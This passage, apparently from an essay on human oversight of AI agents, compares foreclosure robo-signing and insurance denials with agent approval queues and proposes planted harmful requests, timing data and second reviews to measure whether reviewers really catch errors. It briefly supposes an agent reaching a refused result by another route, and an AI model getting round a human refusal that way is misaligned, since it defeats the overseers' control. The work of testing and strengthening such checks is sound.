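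The mortgage settlement was the most specific. A signer had to review the facts personally and confirm that she had seen "competent and reliable evidence" of the borrower's default and the lender's right to foreclose. Companies also had to train their signers, who certified that they had received the training. These rules directly address the signing of unread documents, but a company could have a training certificate for every signer and still employ signers who miss most errors.

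A check also depends on the quality of the evidence. After Wells Fargo began training its signers in October 2010, the inspector general was still concerned that they checked some figures against a screen of compiled data instead of the underlying records. Someone reviewing an agent's work makes the same mistake if she compares the agent's report with a summary the agent also wrote.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, urges banks to match their controls to the risks and scale of their AI use. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an article by Pan in The Business Times, describes this guidance and a more detailed framework for banks to authorise and record agents' actions and escalate them for human review. Pan works for MongoDB, a database company with an interest in the wider use of agents. He argues that a bank should be able to name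 the risk that each human checkpoint controls. He also thinks some checkpoints are worth keeping for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.

Legal rules mostly specify what a reviewer must look at or be able to do, and rarely how many errors she must catch, so a company has to measure for itself how many she does catch.

### Planted cases

A human step can fail at three points, and their combined effect is

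share of harmful actions stopped = shown × refused × upheld

Here "shown" is the share of harmful actions that reach the reviewer, "refused" is the share of those she refuses, and "upheld" is the share of her refusals that prevent the harm. Suppose a filter forwards 90% of harmful actions and the reviewer refuses 75.8% of them, as the volunteers with linked evidence did. If every refusal holds, she stops 68% of the harm. If the agent gets the same result another way after half of her refusals, she stops 34%. With the same filter, a reviewer who refuses 13.6%, the rate in the experiment with planted commands, stops about 12% even if every refusal holds.

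The easiest way to measure the middle term is to plant known harmful requests among the real ones. Airports test baggage screeners this way with threat image projection, which inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. For agents, the software could show a reviewer a request to delete a shared database and discard the request whatever she answers. She should know that the company runs such tests, but not which requests are planted.

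A company needs few planted cases to expose a very weak check. If a reviewer approves all n of them, the highest catch rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a reviewer approves all ten planted requests that she should reject, we can be 95% confident that her catch rate is below 26%. If she approves all 30 out of 30, we can be equally confident that it is below 10%. A person who reviews a tenth of the example fleet's actions answers 800 requests a day, so ten planted cases would add little to her work.

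Showing that a check works well takes longer. If the reviewer refused 120 of 160 planted requests, her estimated catch rate would be 75%, give or take about seven percentage points. The company would also need to know how many harmless requests she refused.

Planted cases may also make a reviewer look better than she is. They make harmful requests more common, and people find common targets more easily. She may also learn to recognise the test writer's style. A company that plants only dramatic deletions won't learn whether she would notice raw rows in an invoice file. It should base some cases on real incidents, including ones in which every step looked normal.

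The company should also find out what the reviewer adds to its other checks. The testers in the experiment with planted commands caught some of them, so their review was not entirely nominal by itself. But as a second check behind the classifier, it would have stopped only six commands that the classifier missed.

### Time and changed decisions

A company can measure time per decision from its ordinary records, without planting anything. Bank of America expected its foreclosure staff to process as many as 50 documents an hour, according to National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans*. If the signers at Wells Fargo and GMAC did nothing but sign documents for eight hours a day, the times compare as follows.

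| Reviewers | Volume | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna doctors | Over 300,000 in two months | 1.2 seconds |
| Wells Fargo signers | Up to 600 a day | 48 seconds |
| GMAC signer | About 400 a day | 72 seconds |
| Bank of America staff | Up to 50 an hour | 72 seconds |

Three of these times are longer than the 33.2 seconds that volunteers typically took to review an agent's request with linked evidence. The volunteers had the relevant facts in front of them, while a signer who wanted to verify an affidavit had to look up the loan's records. A company therefore can't apply one minimum time to every kind of review. It could time a few careful people as they judge typical requests with all the necessary information, and investigate if its ordinary reviewers are much faster.

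Even a very quick decision can be a real one. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a worker who hits a stop button milliseconds before a robot injures someone, having seen everything she needs to know at a glance. Review time is therefore useful for spotting reviews that were too short for anyone to read the evidence, but a long review may only mean that the reviewer left the window open while doing something else.

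Another measure is how often the reviewer changes something by refusing, correcting or questioning a request. Like the approval rate, this share means little without a comparison. The company could give a random sample of the same requests to a second reviewer who has more time and doesn't know the first reviewer's answers. If the first reviewer changed one request in 100 and the second would have changed six, the first probably missed several.

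Appeals are a poor substitute for a second review. Suppose patients had appealed 5% of Cigna's 300,000 denials, or 15,000. Even if 80% of those appeals had succeeded, as in the other part of Cigna's business, they would have corrected 12,000 decisions. If just one in ten of the remaining 285,000 denials had been wrong, 28,500 mistakes would have stood.

### What happens to a reviewer who refuses

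A reviewer may notice a problem and still approve the action because refusing causes her more trouble. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can have this effect. Having to explain their decisions may make people more careful, but a reviewer who has to file a report only when she overrules the system may let a doubtful decision stand. A company could avoid this bias by asking for a short reason for a random sample of both approvals and refusals.

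A heavy workload can put pressure on reviewers even without a bonus for speed. Stephan testified that GMAC didn't tie any of his pay to the number of documents he signed, but the 400 arriving each day were enough to pressure him.

The manager's trial at Wells Fargo was in effect a good test of whether a human check is real. A company could run the same test on purpose by having its reviewers read everything carefully for a week and recording how the queue changes. In the example fleet, one person can just about answer 100 requests an hour at 33.2 seconds each. If careful reading takes a minute per request, she can answer only 60, and another 40 pile up every hour unless the agents wait. The company then has to hire another reviewer, slow its agents down or send her fewer requests. If it tells her to speed up instead, the check becomes nominal.

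It should also record what happens after each refusal. A manager might overrule her, or the agent might reach the same result another way. Either would lower the share of refusals that are upheld without affecting her catch rate on planted cases. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that designers can't stop a reviewer with bad intentions, but that she is more likely to want to do the job well if it is satisfying and she can see that her contribution matters.

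### Interrupting instead of approving

People can control an agent by interrupting it as well as by approving its actions. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models, including sessions in Claude Code. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approved actions automatically more often than new users did, but also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people learn when to step in. It favours better monitoring after release and better cooperation between people and agents.

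The finding is a good reason not to measure control by the number of approvals. A developer who lets the agent run and stops it when it starts on the wrong file may exercise more control than one who clicks yes 50 times. The first developer has causal power as long as the stop button works, and she can use what she knows about the project to decide when to press it.

But users may interrupt more often without catching more errors. Experienced users may give their agents longer and harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. They may also interrupt because they have changed their minds. Users who approve actions automatically see fewer prompts that they could refuse, so some of their interruptions may replace refusals. The study would need to count the harmful actions that users failed to interrupt, which it could do with planted cases.

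Supervision by interruption works only if somebody is watching. One agent in the example fleet acts every three minutes, which is slow enough for a person to follow. All 50 together act every 3.6 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to follow for long. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched even a single agent while it worked. An interruption also comes too late for an action that takes effect at once, such as an email to a customer. Digital Watch reports that only a tiny fraction of the actions in the study were irreversible, but in a large fleet that can still mean several a day.

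Anthropic also found that on complex tasks the agent paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These questions can help the principal correct a misreading before the agent acts on it. But they are not an independent check, because an agent that is confident in the wrong reading of "clean up old branches" has no reason to ask.

### When a weak check makes things worse

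A careless reviewer can be worse than none, even though she will occasionally catch something, because other people may rely on her review and check less carefully themselves. The foreclosure judges relied on the affidavits, and might have demanded more evidence if they had known that nobody had read them.

Sterz and colleagues attribute a general version of this objection to Green, who analysed 41 policy documents on human oversight from around the world. He and other critics argue that people often supervise automated systems badly and that requiring human supervision can legitimise flawed systems. They therefore want evidence that people can supervise a system effectively before anyone relies on them to do so. Other critics add that companies often adopt these systems because they expect them to outperform people, and then put people in charge of catching the systems' mistakes.

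Sterz and colleagues accept much of this but consider the evidence mixed. Operators have found errors in some automated systems, and training and better design can help. Rejecting all human review would remove careful reviewers as well as careless ones.

Green's demand for evidence is unusually easy to meet for software agents. Researchers studying whether a judge detects errors in a risk score may have to wait years to see what defendants do, and may never learn what would have happened after a different decision. A company can plant a request to delete a test database and know immediately whether the reviewer answered correctly. It therefore has little excuse for claiming that human approval protects its customers without knowing how often reviewers catch such requests.

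The figure would also make the claim more honest. "A person approves every payment" suggests near-certain protection, but customers and auditors who read "our reviewers stop one wrong payment in seven" would see that they need other safeguards. Such a reviewer may still be worth having if the payments are large, but she does the most harm when the company uses her as a reason not to set a spending cap.

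### Blame without control

A human approver also gives people someone to blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for a risk if and only if she has causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. By that standard, a reviewer who can't see the relevant facts isn't responsible for missing them, even if her name is on the approval.

*Don't blame me* (2026) found a similar pattern in people's own sense of responsibility. In an experiment, people supervised a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. The paper recommends that designers give people both the information and a real chance to prevent harm. The experiment measured how participants saw their own role, so it can't settle who deserved the blame.

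Under a literal reading of the account by Sterz and colleagues, some reviewers would escape responsibility they should bear. A developer with a clear prompt and plenty of time may click yes without reading it. She doesn't know what she has approved, so she would lack the knowledge that responsibility requires. But she is responsible for not knowing, because she could easily have found out. A better test would be what a reviewer could reasonably have learned in the time she had.

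On that version, the developer has little excuse, but a reviewer who must answer 100 requests an hour has a much better one. More of the responsibility then lies with the manager who set that pace. He can hire another reviewer, slow the agents down, or plant a few bad requests to measure how many the reviewer catches. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility for the same risk, so the reviewer may still be responsible for requests she had time to read. At Wells Fargo, signers and middle managers said that senior managers knew nobody was reading the affidavits. The senior managers did not sign the affidavits, but they could change the workload.
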